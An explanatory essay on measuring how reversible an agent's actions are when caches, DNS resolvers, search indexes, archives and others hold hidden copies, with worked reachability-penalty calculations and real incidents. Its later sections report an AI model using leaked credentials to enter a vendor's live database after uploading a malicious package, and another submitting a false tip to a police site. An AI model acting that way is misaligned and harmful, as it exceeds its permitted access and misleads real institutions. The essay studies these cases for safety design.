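# Measuring irreversibility when an agent's effects are copied by systems it cannot observe

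## What makes an action reversible, and what does a hidden copy change?

An action is reversible if the agent that took it can afterwards return the world to how it was. Designers of artificial agents want to measure this because an agent that can estimate what an action would make unrecoverable can avoid the worst actions without a list of forbidden ones. Formal measures of irreversibility come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by collecting reward, and automated planning, in which a program searches for actions that lead to a goal. The usual examples are physical and visible, such as a broken vase or a box stuck in a corner. Agents that work on the internet face a further difficulty because other systems copy the effects of their actions.

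Suppose an agent maintains a shop's website. At nine on Monday morning it publishes a page with the wrong price for a bicycle. At ten a crawler, a program that visits websites and stores their contents, copies the page. At noon the agent notices the mistake and deletes the page. It then checks that the address returns "not found" and that the site's files match Sunday's backup. As far as the agent can tell, everything is as it was on Sunday. But the wrong price is still in someone else's database. This is a hidden copy, a record held by a system that the agent can neither observe nor control.

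Every system in this story worked correctly. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines what web requests mean, defines DELETE as a request to remove the link between an address and its content, rather than "an expectation that the previously associated information be deleted". Even the shop's own server may keep the text. *HTTP Caching*, a companion standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers caches, which store pages to answer later requests faster. It requires a cache to invalidate its copy when a successful delete request passes through it. It also states that the request has this effect only in the caches on its route, and a crawler's database is not on that route.

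### States, observations and beliefs

The usual model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of states, a state being a full description of the environment at one moment. For the shop, two yes-or-no facts will do, and they give four states:

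| State | Page on the site | Copy elsewhere | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | no | no | no page |
| live | yes | no | page |
| live-copied | yes | yes | page |
| deleted-copied | no | yes | no page |

The set of actions $A$ consists of publish, delete and do nothing. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It includes the effect of the crawler, which may change the state from live to live-copied while the page is up, even if the agent does nothing. The reward $R(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$, perhaps one point for each product page it publishes. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

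The Markov condition requires that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A customer is more likely to demand the wrong price on Tuesday in the deleted-copied state than in the clean state, even though the website is identical in both. A model that merges the two states therefore cannot predict the future correctly from the present, so the state must include the copy whether or not the agent can see it.

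An MDP also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. The partially observable version (POMDP) drops this assumption and adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent then works from a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the states, and updates it after every action and observation:

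$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with an agent in a row of four squares. The agent can recognise the goal square, but the other three look alike. It starts with a belief of one third in each of those three, tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. Its beliefs become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost square is 0.736. Not seeing the goal is informative because the agent would very probably have reached it from some squares.

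The shop's agent gets no such help. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a crawler copies a live page with probability 0.2 in any hour. After three hours the agent should believe with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ that no copy exists and with probability 0.488 that one does. It then deletes the page and observes "no page". $O$ is 1 for this observation in both clean and deleted-copied, so the update leaves the probabilities unchanged. The agent now knows that the page is off the site but has learned nothing about whether a copy exists. If it took the observation as proof of a clean state, it would be inferring too much, even though the observation is true.

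Two recent works on agents built from language models make a similar distinction between what the agent knows and what it has done. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how such agents recover from faults, separates the reply an agent gets from a tool call from the change the call makes outside. Its formal set-up allows for a network that loses the reply after the change has gone through, so that the agent does not know it has acted. The shop's agent does get a reply, but the reply covers only part of the change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that one can always roll back an agent's context and beliefs by cutting the context short, while the outside world may not allow a rollback. Rolling back the shop's agent in this way would make matters worse, because the agent would lose its record of publishing the page, which was its only reason to suspect a copy.

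### What "undo" can mean

In the weakest sense, an agent can undo an action if an undo operation exists, such as a delete command, a revert button, or a cancellation form. In *Can You Undo It?*, a study of whether AI agents can take back their tool calls, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) judge that this alone does not justify letting an agent act without approval. In one test, they created a database table with automatically numbered rows and then dropped it. The drop command worked, but the database still contained an empty internal table that had not been there before the test.

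Exact restoration asks for more: a return to the earlier state in every respect that the chosen description includes. Planning theory has a compact definition. In Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, a state is a set of true facts, and an action makes some facts true and others false. Write $a[s]$ for the result of action $a$ in state $s$. Given a set of states $S$, the action is uniformly $S$-reversible if there is a single sequence of actions $\pi$ such that

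$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

for every $s$ in $S$ in which the agent can take $a$. The equals sign is strict, but it compares only the facts that the modeller wrote down. Describe the shop with one fact, "the page is up", and consider publishing from the state in which it is not. The action is reversible, and "delete" is the reverse plan. Now add the fact "someone else holds a copy" and let publishing make both facts true. Deletion removes only the first, the agent has no action that removes the second, and publishing is no longer reversible from the clean state. The shop, the crawler and the commands are the same in both versions. Oddly, publishing the page a second time, from deleted-copied, comes out as reversible again, because the copy is by then part of the state to which the agent has to return.

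Crawling is a matter of chance, so a better model gives publishing two possible outcomes, copied and not copied. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes weak reversal, in which some path back exists from every outcome, from strong reversal, in which a policy guarantees the return given enough attempts. The paper also assigns costs to reversal. In its example, a shopping agent can reverse adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Reversing an order may cost 12 even if all goes well, because the agent has to return shipped goods at a cost of 10, search for the item again and put it back in the cart. Publishing the bicycle page is not even weakly reversible, because no path leads back from the copied outcome. The paper's theory also assumes that the agent can observe which outcome occurred, whereas the shop's agent does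 not know whether the page was copied.

Waghmare and Sufi set three practical conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the acting party must have the power to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The shop's agent met the first two conditions, since it had Sunday's backup and the right to restore it, but it failed the third. That third condition explicitly accounts for the copy, whereas the planning definition does so only if the modeller has included the copy among the facts.

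Compensation means aiming for an acceptable substitute instead of restoring the earlier state. The shop could publish a correction, or honour the wrong price for anyone who relied on it. In database research, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe compensation as undoing a transaction's effects by their meaning, and accept that the result may differ from the state that would have held without the transaction. Their everyday example is a customer who returns goods and gets store credit. Whether a substitute is acceptable depends on somebody's standards, so compensation can succeed where exact restoration is impossible, but someone can still find it inadequate after every technical step has worked.

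### Copies that expire, copies on request, copies that stay

The shop's prospects after the deletion depend on who holds the copy and under what terms. In the mildest case, the copy expires. A web server can send a page with a max-age, the number of seconds after which a cache must treat its copy as stale. The cache may keep the stale copy, and the IETF standard lets it serve that copy under some conditions. To prevent this, the server must add a stricter instruction that forbids reusing the stale copy until the cache has checked with the server. The copy then goes out of use on schedule, and the agent only has to wait.

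Other copies disappear if their holder agrees to remove them, as when the operator of a search index accepts removal requests. The agent can ask, but the holder decides, and the agent may never learn the outcome. Researchers disagree on whether to call this reversible. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, count an effect as reversible if either the agent or someone else can negate it, as when another person has to repaint a wall the agent scuffed. Waghmare and Sufi require that the acting party need no other person's intervention, which rules the same case out. For a web page, the stricter reading seems safer, since an unanswered request leaves the copy in place.

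Other copies stay, such as one in an archive that never deletes or a file on a stranger's laptop. Neither the agent's actions nor waiting can restore the clean state. Yet after deletion the agent observes "no page" whether the hidden copy will expire within the hour or outlast the shop. Saisubramanian and colleagues list reversibility and observability as separate properties of a side effect, and hidden copies show why they should be separate. Ignoring hidden copies leaves their damage out of the measure, while penalizing them all equally hides large differences in how long that damage lasts.

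Any of these copies can acquire downstream references, which are things others have built on the effect. For example, a price-comparison site may repeat the price, and a rival may lower its own to match. Korth and colleagues call a transaction "externalized" once other transactions have read its results, and call those others its dependent transactions. In their store example, the original sale may already have triggered an order to a supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and taking the goods back doesn't cancel either. A downstream reference can therefore turn an expiring copy into a lasting effect, as when the rival keeps its lower price after the cache has dropped the page.

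Restoring the earlier state may then do harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer then change another paragraph, before restoring the file from a snapshot taken before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, the restoration erased the second writer's work. A procedure that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but it had to leave the file unchanged when the agent and the second writer had changed the same line. As others build more on an effect, exact restoration becomes less attractive and the agent has to rely more on compensation.

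### Putting a price on impact

A designer who wants an agent to take such damage into account can subtract a penalty from its reward. The target is the side effect, a change that the agent causes and that its stated objective did not ask for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each time $t$ the agent receives

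$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action has led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state with which the designer compares it. The baseline might be the state in which the agent started, or the state that would have come about had it done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and the factor $\beta$ sets how heavily that number weighs against the task. Krakovna and colleagues want a weight at which an agent will walk around a vase, since the detour costs little, but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

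On Monday at noon, the present state is deleted-copied, and the baseline is clean under either choice. If $d$ compares those two states, there is a difference to measure. If it compares what the agent observes in each, the inputs are identical, so any $d$ that returns zero for identical inputs returns zero here. The formula takes states as inputs, and Krakovna and colleagues work in an MDP, where the agent receives the state itself at every step. Outside a simulator, somebody has to supply the information about the copy.

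In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) name a third component besides the baseline and the measure, a model that the agent uses to predict what its action will change. The agent can account for a hidden copy only if this model predicts one, for example because crawlers tend to copy live pages. Telling the agent to count every change would not solve the problem. Naiff and Goel point out that every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and a measure that penalized all of those changes would obscure the ones people care about. Someone has to choose which changes count, and a copy in a stranger's database is easy to leave out.

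For any measure, we need to know whether it penalizes the copy and what information it uses to do so. The agent might compute the penalty from the full state, from a belief that assigns probability 0.488 to a copy it will never see, or from an observation that is the same at noon on Monday as on Sunday.

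## Which undo operations leave copies behind?

The cases below are real, unlike the bicycle price example. In each, a record of an action stayed in a system the actor did not control, usually after somebody had undone the action as far as they could. The cases run roughly from copies that lasted hours to copies that nobody expects to disappear. They can't show how often undo operations fail this way, because a case becomes public only when somebody finds the copy.

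### Caches, and the record that Slack withdrew

Web caches hold the most ordinary copies, and a delete request affects only the caches on its route. Under the IETF standard, those caches can either remove the page or mark it as needing a check with the server before reuse. The shop's request at noon may pass through a single cache, while the customer's browser and office cache keep their copies. A newer extension to HTTP lets a server group its pages and invalidate a whole group with one reply, which helps when a single change affects many pages, but only caches that receive the reply act on it.

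The agent can still work out how long cached copies of a deleted page should stay fresh, without seeing the copies or knowing how many there are. If the server sent the page with a max-age of one hour and the agent deleted it at noon, no cache should treat its copy as fresh after one o'clock. If the server gave no lifetime, a cache may estimate one, and the HTTP caching standard mentions a tenth of the time since the page last changed as a typical choice. A cache that fetched a wrong price an hour after publication would then treat it as fresh for six minutes, but a page that had been unchanged for a hundred days could stay fresh for another ten.

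Such a bound helps only if the agent has it right. On 30 September 2021, engineers at Slack, a workplace messaging service, withdrew a Domain Name System (DNS) record that servers around the world had stored for up to 24 hours. The engineers had believed that nobody cached records of that kind. Slack describes what followed in *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers*.

DNS translates names such as slack.com into numerical addresses that computers use to connect. A user's device normally sends its request to a recursive resolver, a server that finds the answer and stores it for later requests. Internet providers, employers and companies such as Google run these resolvers. Slack was adding DNSSEC, an extension that lets resolvers detect forged answers. Slack signs its own records with a key. The .com zone, a directory of all names ending in .com that a different organisation runs, publishes a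 DS record showing that Slack's records should be signed. If a resolver has the DS record but cannot find valid signatures, it returns an error.

Slack tried twice to introduce DNSSEC on slack.com, on 7 and 8 September. Both times users reported problems before Slack had published the DS record, and Slack rolled the change back without making anything worse. On 30 September it signed its records, waited three hours, published the DS record and repeated its checks, which all passed. Then some users reported that their devices could not find Slack. The engineers removed the DS record from the .com zone, but the error rate stayed the same for nearly an hour. They then switched off signing as well, hoping to return to the "last previous healthy state".

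The outage immediately got much worse. Resolvers that had stored the DS record still required signatures, which Slack had just stopped providing, so they returned an error for every lookup of slack.com. DS records in the .com zone have a cache time of 24 hours, which a domain's owner cannot change, though some resolvers apply a lower limit, such as six hours at Google. There had been no DS record to cache in Slack's two earlier attempts, so those rollbacks seemed to confirm the expert advice its engineers had received that resolvers never cached these records.

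After the second rollback, Slack's settings matched those from before the attempt and the .com zone no longer listed the DS record, but more people had lost the service than an hour earlier. The stored DS record had done no damage while Slack's records were still signed, and it broke lookups only once the old settings were restored. A measure that compared Slack's own settings with the earlier ones would have scored this harmful rollback as a complete success.

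Slack could not have recovered by reversing the rollback either. It had deleted signing keys in the process, and Amazon, which ran the DNS service, later confirmed that one of them would have been different after the reversal, so resolvers would have kept rejecting the answers. The engineers did not know this at the time. They held back because they mistakenly feared that signing again would restart the 24 hours.

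The outage ended at different times for different users. Slack asked large internet providers and resolver operators to flush their caches, and it used Google's and Cloudflare's public web pages to clear its name from their resolvers. Bill (2021), an operator, reported on a mailing list for network engineers flushing the cache as soon as Slack had fixed its side. Users of smaller resolvers that nobody had flushed had to wait for the record to expire. Slack says the outage affected less than 1% of its online users over 24 hours, and The Stack's *Slack outage* gives the figure as tens of thousands of people.

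Slack's engineers could have found many of these copies if they had looked, because anyone can query a public resolver. The rollback happened at 10:02 a.m. Pacific time, according to The Stack. At 11:16, van Dijk (2021), in *slack.com bogus*, told other DNS engineers that some resolvers were still returning the DS record. A company's private resolver is harder to inspect, since it normally answers only the company's own staff. Slack learned about the copies in private resolvers from complaints and from data that its apps sent to slackb.com, a separate domain that still worked. Amazon's web console displays a warning when someone switches off signing, but Slack missed it because it made the change through Terraform, an automation tool.

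The original fault, which had led Slack to start undoing its changes, also involved a cached answer. Amazon's service had a bug in how it handled wildcard records, which answer for every name under a domain. When a device asked for an IPv6 address for app.slack.com, the service correctly replied that there was none, but the signed reply failed to show that an IPv4 address existed. Some resolvers, including Google's, stored the reply, treated it as meaning that the name had no address at all, and gave that answer to other people who used the same regional cache. A lookup by one user's device could therefore leave behind a copy that cut off other users, even though most designers would class a lookup as a read-only action with nothing to undo.

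### Search indexes and what people build on them

A search engine detects that a page is gone only when its crawler next visits the address. An owner who cannot wait has to request removal. Google, for example, gives verified site owners a tool that hides an address from its results for about six months, by which time the owner should have deleted the page or marked it as not for indexing. Owners sometimes undermine this by also blocking the crawler from their site. The crawler then cannot read the instruction to drop the page, and the old entry can stay in the index for longer.

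OpenAI lets ChatGPT users create a public link to a conversation, and for a while the sharing window included a box that made the conversation discoverable in web searches. At the end of July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google was listing thousands of these conversations, some about people's health or private lives. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option and said it was working with search engines to remove what they had indexed. Users could also delete their links, which took the conversations off OpenAI's public pages, but they had no control over anyone else's copies.

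The conversations soon dropped out of Google's results, so the request worked for the search index, but it came too late for copies that others had already made. In August the technology news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. It also reported that more than 130,000 conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots were readable in the Internet Archive, a library that keeps old web pages. A user could look up a link in Google or in the archive, but could not check the researcher's files or even find out that they existed.

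In February 2025, the security company Lasso Security described a similar problem with code stored on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. An owner can switch a repository (a project's collection of files) from public to private, after which strangers who visit its address get a "not found" page. Lasso discovered that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot could still produce material from one of Lasso's own repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake. Microsoft's search engine Bing had stored the pages while they were public, and Copilot drew on those stored copies.

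Lasso then compiled a list of repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 and checked which had since become private or disappeared. It found that Copilot could still reach the contents of more than 20,000 of these, belonging to over 16,000 organisations. Lasso sells protection for companies that use AI, so it had an interest in the result, but anyone could repeat its basic test by asking Copilot about a repository that GitHub no longer showed.

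Microsoft's first remedy, like the owners' attempts, left the copies in place. After Lasso reported the problem in late 2024, Bing stopped offering its cached pages to the public, but Copilot could still read them. This was arguably worse for a repository's owner than before, because the public cache had been the easiest place to check, and someone who checked Bing by hand would now have concluded that the copies were gone.

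### Git histories and web archives

GitHub is built on Git, a system that programmers use to keep every version of a project. Git saves each version as a commit and identifies it by a hash, a long string of characters computed from the contents. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work. If a programmer commits a file with a password in it, they can later delete the branch or rewrite the history so that no branch leads to the bad commit. But the commit stays in storage as a dangling object, and anyone who knows its hash can still open it.

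On the programmer's own computer, Git by default keeps an abandoned commit in its log for 30 days, and its clean-up routine then deletes objects more than two weeks old. This delay is meant to let people recover work they threw away by accident. But if the commit contains a password, the stored object that makes the deletion reversible also makes the leak hard to reverse. Rewarding an agent for keeping deletions recoverable would therefore, in this case, reward it for keeping copies of the password.

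Once the programmer has pushed the commit to GitHub, they can't complete the clean-up themselves. GitHub stores a repository together with its forks, the versions that other users have copied to their own accounts, and all of them share one pool of commits. In July 2024, Truffle Security, a company that hunts for leaked passwords and keys, showed that deleting a fork can leave its commits accessible. Its staff forked a public repository, committed a secret to the fork and deleted the fork, but could still open the commit through the original repository. Opening a commit this way requires its hash, but GitHub accepts a shortened hash of as few as four characters. Each character has 16 possible values, so a program can easily try all $16^4 = 65{,}536$ combinations. GitHub said it had designed forks to work this way.

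GitHub's support staff can purge such a commit from the company's servers on request. They cannot remove it from the computers of people who have already downloaded the repository, and GitHub's instructions tell owners to contact those people themselves. The instructions advise owners to revoke the password or key first, which makes it useless to everyone who has a copy, including people the owner will never hear of. Revocation is compensation in the sense used earlier, and an unusually good kind, because it deals with all the hidden copies without finding any of them. It works because a password matters only as long as some other system accepts it, so it cannot be used for a medical history or an embarrassing letter.

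Web archives are meant to keep pages after their owners have removed them. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated captures of web pages and lets any visitor request a new one. A site owner can ask the archive to exclude captures, and it often agrees, but without a request they have no end date. Anyone can type in an address and see the dates of its captures. If the shop's agent found a capture of its bicycle page there, it would have good evidence that deletion had not restored the earlier state, though finding none would not rule out copies elsewhere.

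Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes a new collection of billions of web pages roughly every month for anyone to download, and AI developers have trained many language models on its files. Removing a page from Common Crawl's archives would not remove it from copies people have already downloaded. Several publishers asked Common Crawl to remove their articles, and it indicated that it was complying, but the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that the articles were still in the archives. Common Crawl's director explained that the file format was meant to be immutable. Meanwhile, the search tool on the organisation's website showed no captures for some of those publishers.

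That last detail matters for any agent that checks its own work. The publishers had a known holder, a request procedure and a way to verify the outcome, far more than the shop's agent had, yet the verification gave the wrong answer. An agent that relied on the search result would have become more confident in the clean state without good reason, unless it also allowed for the possibility that the tool was hiding entries.

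In February 2025, Truffle Security reported that it had searched Common Crawl's December 2024 collection for passwords and access keys and found nearly 12,000 that still worked. Their owners may have since removed them from the original pages, but this would have achieved little unless they also revoked the credentials, because the copies in the collection would still work.

### Copies that others have run, filed or cited

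In all these cases, someone might read the copy. When the copy is software, other people's machines may also run it, so even an hour of exposure can matter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's AI models, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security exercise. PyPI is the public registry from which most programmers install Python software. Its security systems automatically removed the package after roughly one hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

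Anthropic returned to the case six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in closed environments to check them for malware. This makes the spread less alarming, because such vendors expect to run hostile code. But one vendor's scanner leaked login credentials while installing the package, and Anthropic reports that the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

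PyPI's removal worked as well as a removal can. PyPI acted quickly and without a request, and afterward nobody could install the package from the registry. But the removal had no effect on systems that had already run the code or on leaked credentials, which only the vendor could replace. The code reported back to a collection point that the model had set up, so the model could see machines installing its package, but it interpreted them as scripted parts of the exercise. The affected company had not noticed the incident. Anthropic found it only in late July 2026, when it reviewed the logs of about 141,000 test runs after another developer had disclosed a similar case.

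A slower case began on 18 July 2026 on a website where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed it in October, among several cases that the company judged to have had minimal real-world impact. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m., the model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, and submitted it.

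Nobody tried to undo the false tip for 81 days, because nobody who could have done so knew about it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police looked for the tip only after that and found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The site had never forwarded it to investigators. The police have not explained why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to say how much of the good outcome was luck. If a detective had received the tip in July, the department might have spent weeks on a witness who did not exist, and withdrawing the tip in October would not have recovered that time.

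The tip also shows that a list of destructive actions is a poor guide to what an agent can undo. The instructions sorted actions by their effect on the website, and submitting a form does almost nothing to a website. The submission may have looked small and harmless to the model, but it created a record in a police system that the model could not inspect, correct or delete.

Scientific journals have faced the same problem for much longer and have mostly given up on exact restoration. When a journal retracts a paper because of fraud or serious error, it normally leaves the paper online, marks it as retracted and publishes a notice with the reasons. Readers who visit the journal's page will see the warning, but those who have an old PDF or copy the reference from someone else's bibliography may not.

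In a 2021 study of biomedical research, the information scientists Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited one of 7,813 retracted papers after its retraction. Only about 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction. Some of the others will have been harmless, for instance where the authors had finished their manuscript before the notice appeared or cited the paper for a minor point. Still, a rate this low suggests that most authors did not know about the retraction. In an earlier study, Schneider and other colleagues found that papers were still citing a clinical trial report with falsified data 11 years after its retraction, nearly always without mentioning the retraction.

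These copies are unusual because almost everything about them is public. Citation databases list the papers that cite a retracted one, so a journal could write to every author concerned. Some reference managers now warn users when their library contains a retracted paper, which brings the correction to the copy. Neither step removes a conclusion that a later paper has already drawn from the retracted one, and the later paper has citations of its own. A journal can see most of the copies but cannot change them, whereas the agent in the bicycle price example could not see the copy.

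The table compares the cases. Its last column shows whether the actor could have discovered the copy with the means available at the time.

| Case | Visible state restored? | Who held the copy | How long it lasted | Could the actor have known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted web page in HTTP caches | Yes | Browsers and caches off the request's route | Usually until the max-age runs out | The time limit yes, the individual copies mostly no |
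| Slack's DS record, 2021 | Yes, and this made the outage worse | DNS resolvers | Up to 24 hours, less where operators flushed it | Yes for public resolvers, hardly for private ones |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations, 2025 | Yes, once the user deleted the link | Google, the Internet Archive, a researcher | Soon gone from Google, no fixed end elsewhere | Yes for Google and the archive, no for the researcher's files |
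| GitHub repositories made private | Yes | Bing, with access through Copilot | Months or more | Only by asking Copilot or searching Bing's cache |
| Git commits removed from a branch | Yes | GitHub's shared storage, forks, other people's computers | Weeks on the programmer's machine, no fixed end elsewhere | Yes on GitHub, no for private downloads |
| Pages in web archives | Yes | Wayback Machine, Common Crawl and its users | No fixed end | Yes for the Wayback Machine, unreliably for Common Crawl |
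| Package on PyPI, 2026 | Yes, by PyPI after about an hour | 15 systems that ran it | Leaked credentials work until their owner replaces them | Yes, but the model misread what it saw |
| False police tip, 2026 | No attempt for 81 days | The police website's tip records | At least 81 days | Anthropic yes, from its own logs |
| Retracted papers | In part, since the paper stays up with a warning | Readers, and later papers that cite it | Years | Largely yes, through citation databases |

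## How does a reachability penalty score an action that has been copied?

A reachability penalty scores an action by which states the agent can no longer reach after taking it. Once a crawler has copied the shop's page, the agent cannot return to a state without the copy, so the penalty can reflect the damage as long as the underlying model includes the copy. The size and timing of the penalty depend a good deal on technical design choices.

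Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, proposed the best-known version, which they revised and retitled in 2019. The formulas here follow the revision. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant states count as less reachable. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state two steps away has reachability $0.99^2\approx 0.98$. A state that the agent can never reach has an infinite $N$ and so a reachability of 0. In the undiscounted version, time doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving:

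$$R_1(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,P\left(N_\pi(x;y)<\infty\right)$$

The simplest penalty built on this is unreachability, which measures how hard it is to return from the present state $s_t$ to the baseline $s'_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t)=1-R(s_t;s'_t)$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible step. An agent that has broken one vase therefore pays as much as an agent that has broken a hundred, and it has no reason to spare the next one. Relative reachability is meant to fix this by looking at every state in the set $S$ instead of only the baseline:

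$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\left(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\right)$$

For each state $s$, the term in brackets is the reachability the agent has lost compared with the baseline. Taking the maximum with 0, which the paper calls truncation, ignores states that have become easier to reach. Dividing by the number of states $|S|$ turns the total into an average between 0 and 1.

### The bicycle page in four states

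Krakovna and colleagues did not study copying. The shop calculations in the rest of this section are new and apply the published formulas to invented figures.

Label the shop's four states A (clean), B (live), C (live-copied) and D (deleted-copied). After each action, if the page is up and no copy exists yet, the crawler copies it with probability $q=0.2$. Nobody can remove a copy. Deleting takes the page down before the crawler gets its chance, so deletion from B always leads back to A. The undiscounted reachabilities are:

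| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the entry from A to B is a fraction. To reach B, the agent has to publish the page and the crawler has to miss it on its first chance, which happens with probability 0.8. If the crawler doesn't miss it, the agent can never reach B. The agent can reach C from A with certainty by leaving the page up until the crawler comes, and can then reach D with certainty by deleting the page. From C and D, the agent can only move back and forth between the two.

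Take A as the baseline. If the crawler copies the page at once, the agent is in C and the penalty is

$$d_{RR}(C;A)=\tfrac14\left[(1-0)+(0.8-0)+(1-1)+(1-1)\right]=0.45$$

If the crawler misses the page, the agent is in B and the penalty is

$$d_{RR}(B;A)=\tfrac14\left[(1-1)+\max(0.8-1,0)+(1-1)+(1-1)\right]=0$$

The expected relative reachability penalty for publishing is therefore $0.2\times0.45+0.8\times0=0.09$. The expected unreachability penalty is 0.2, because a copy makes A completely unreachable. Discounting with $\gamma_r=0.99$ raises the relative reachability penalty only slightly, to 0.0916, mostly because deleting an uncopied page takes one step.

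The rows for C and D are identical, so deleting the page after the crawler has copied it leaves the penalty at 0.45. This part of the result seems right, since the deletion did not restore Sunday's state and the agent gets no credit for restoring it.

Now suppose that the designer keeps the same formula but models only what the agent can observe, "page" and "no page", which leaves out whether the crawler has copied the page. The agent can get from either state to the other, so all four reachabilities are 1 and the penalty is 0 whether or not a copy exists. With discounting, the penalty for publishing is $\tfrac12(1-0.99)=0.005$ while the page is up, and it returns to 0 when the agent deletes the page.

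A designer could easily leave that fact out by following reasonable advice. In their critical review of these penalties, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) pass on a warning against describing states in too much detail. For example, an agent that forecasts sales should not model each potential customer separately.

The agent would not learn the missing fact from experience. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent starts by assuming that it cannot get from any state to a different one, and it updates this assumption as it makes transitions. An agent that learned this way from observations alone would delete a page once, see "no page", and conclude that publishing is fully reversible. Every later deletion would seem to confirm this. Even if the agent saw the full state, the reachabilities it learned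 would be slightly off, because the update does not account for chance. After one lucky move from A to B, the agent would record a reachability of 1 instead of 0.8, and the penalty for a copy would rise from 0.45 to 0.5.

### Three baselines and a late crawler

So far the baseline has been A. The two baselines already mentioned are the starting-state baseline, which is the state in which the agent started, and the inaction baseline, which is the state that would hold if the agent had done nothing. Designers often use a third, the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would hold if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

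The starting-state and inaction baselines are the same for the bicycle page, because without the agent there would be no page to copy. They differ when others also act. Suppose a colleague puts up a sale page and the crawler copies it. With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for the copy, so it has a reason to take down the colleague's page before the crawler arrives. Krakovna and colleagues call such behavior interference. With the inaction baseline, the comparison state also includes the colleague's page and its copy, so the agent is not penalized for them.

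The stepwise baseline can miss a copy that is made late. Suppose the crawler doesn't copy the bicycle page at first but copies it one step later, while the agent does nothing. Doing nothing is also the baseline for that step, so both sides of the comparison contain the copy and the penalty is 0. If the page stays up for ten steps, the probability of a copy is $1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$, but the total expected penalty is still the 0.09 from the first step. The other two baselines compare the present with A, so they give a penalty of 0.45 at every step once the copy exists.

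Even the zero penalty for an idle agent depends on the crawler behaving the same way in both branches of the comparison. If the designer simulates the baseline with a separate random draw, the crawler may copy the real page and miss the simulated one. This happens with probability $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ and gives a penalty of $d_{RR}(C;B)=0.5$, so an agent that does nothing while the page is uncopied would receive an average penalty of 0.08 per step.

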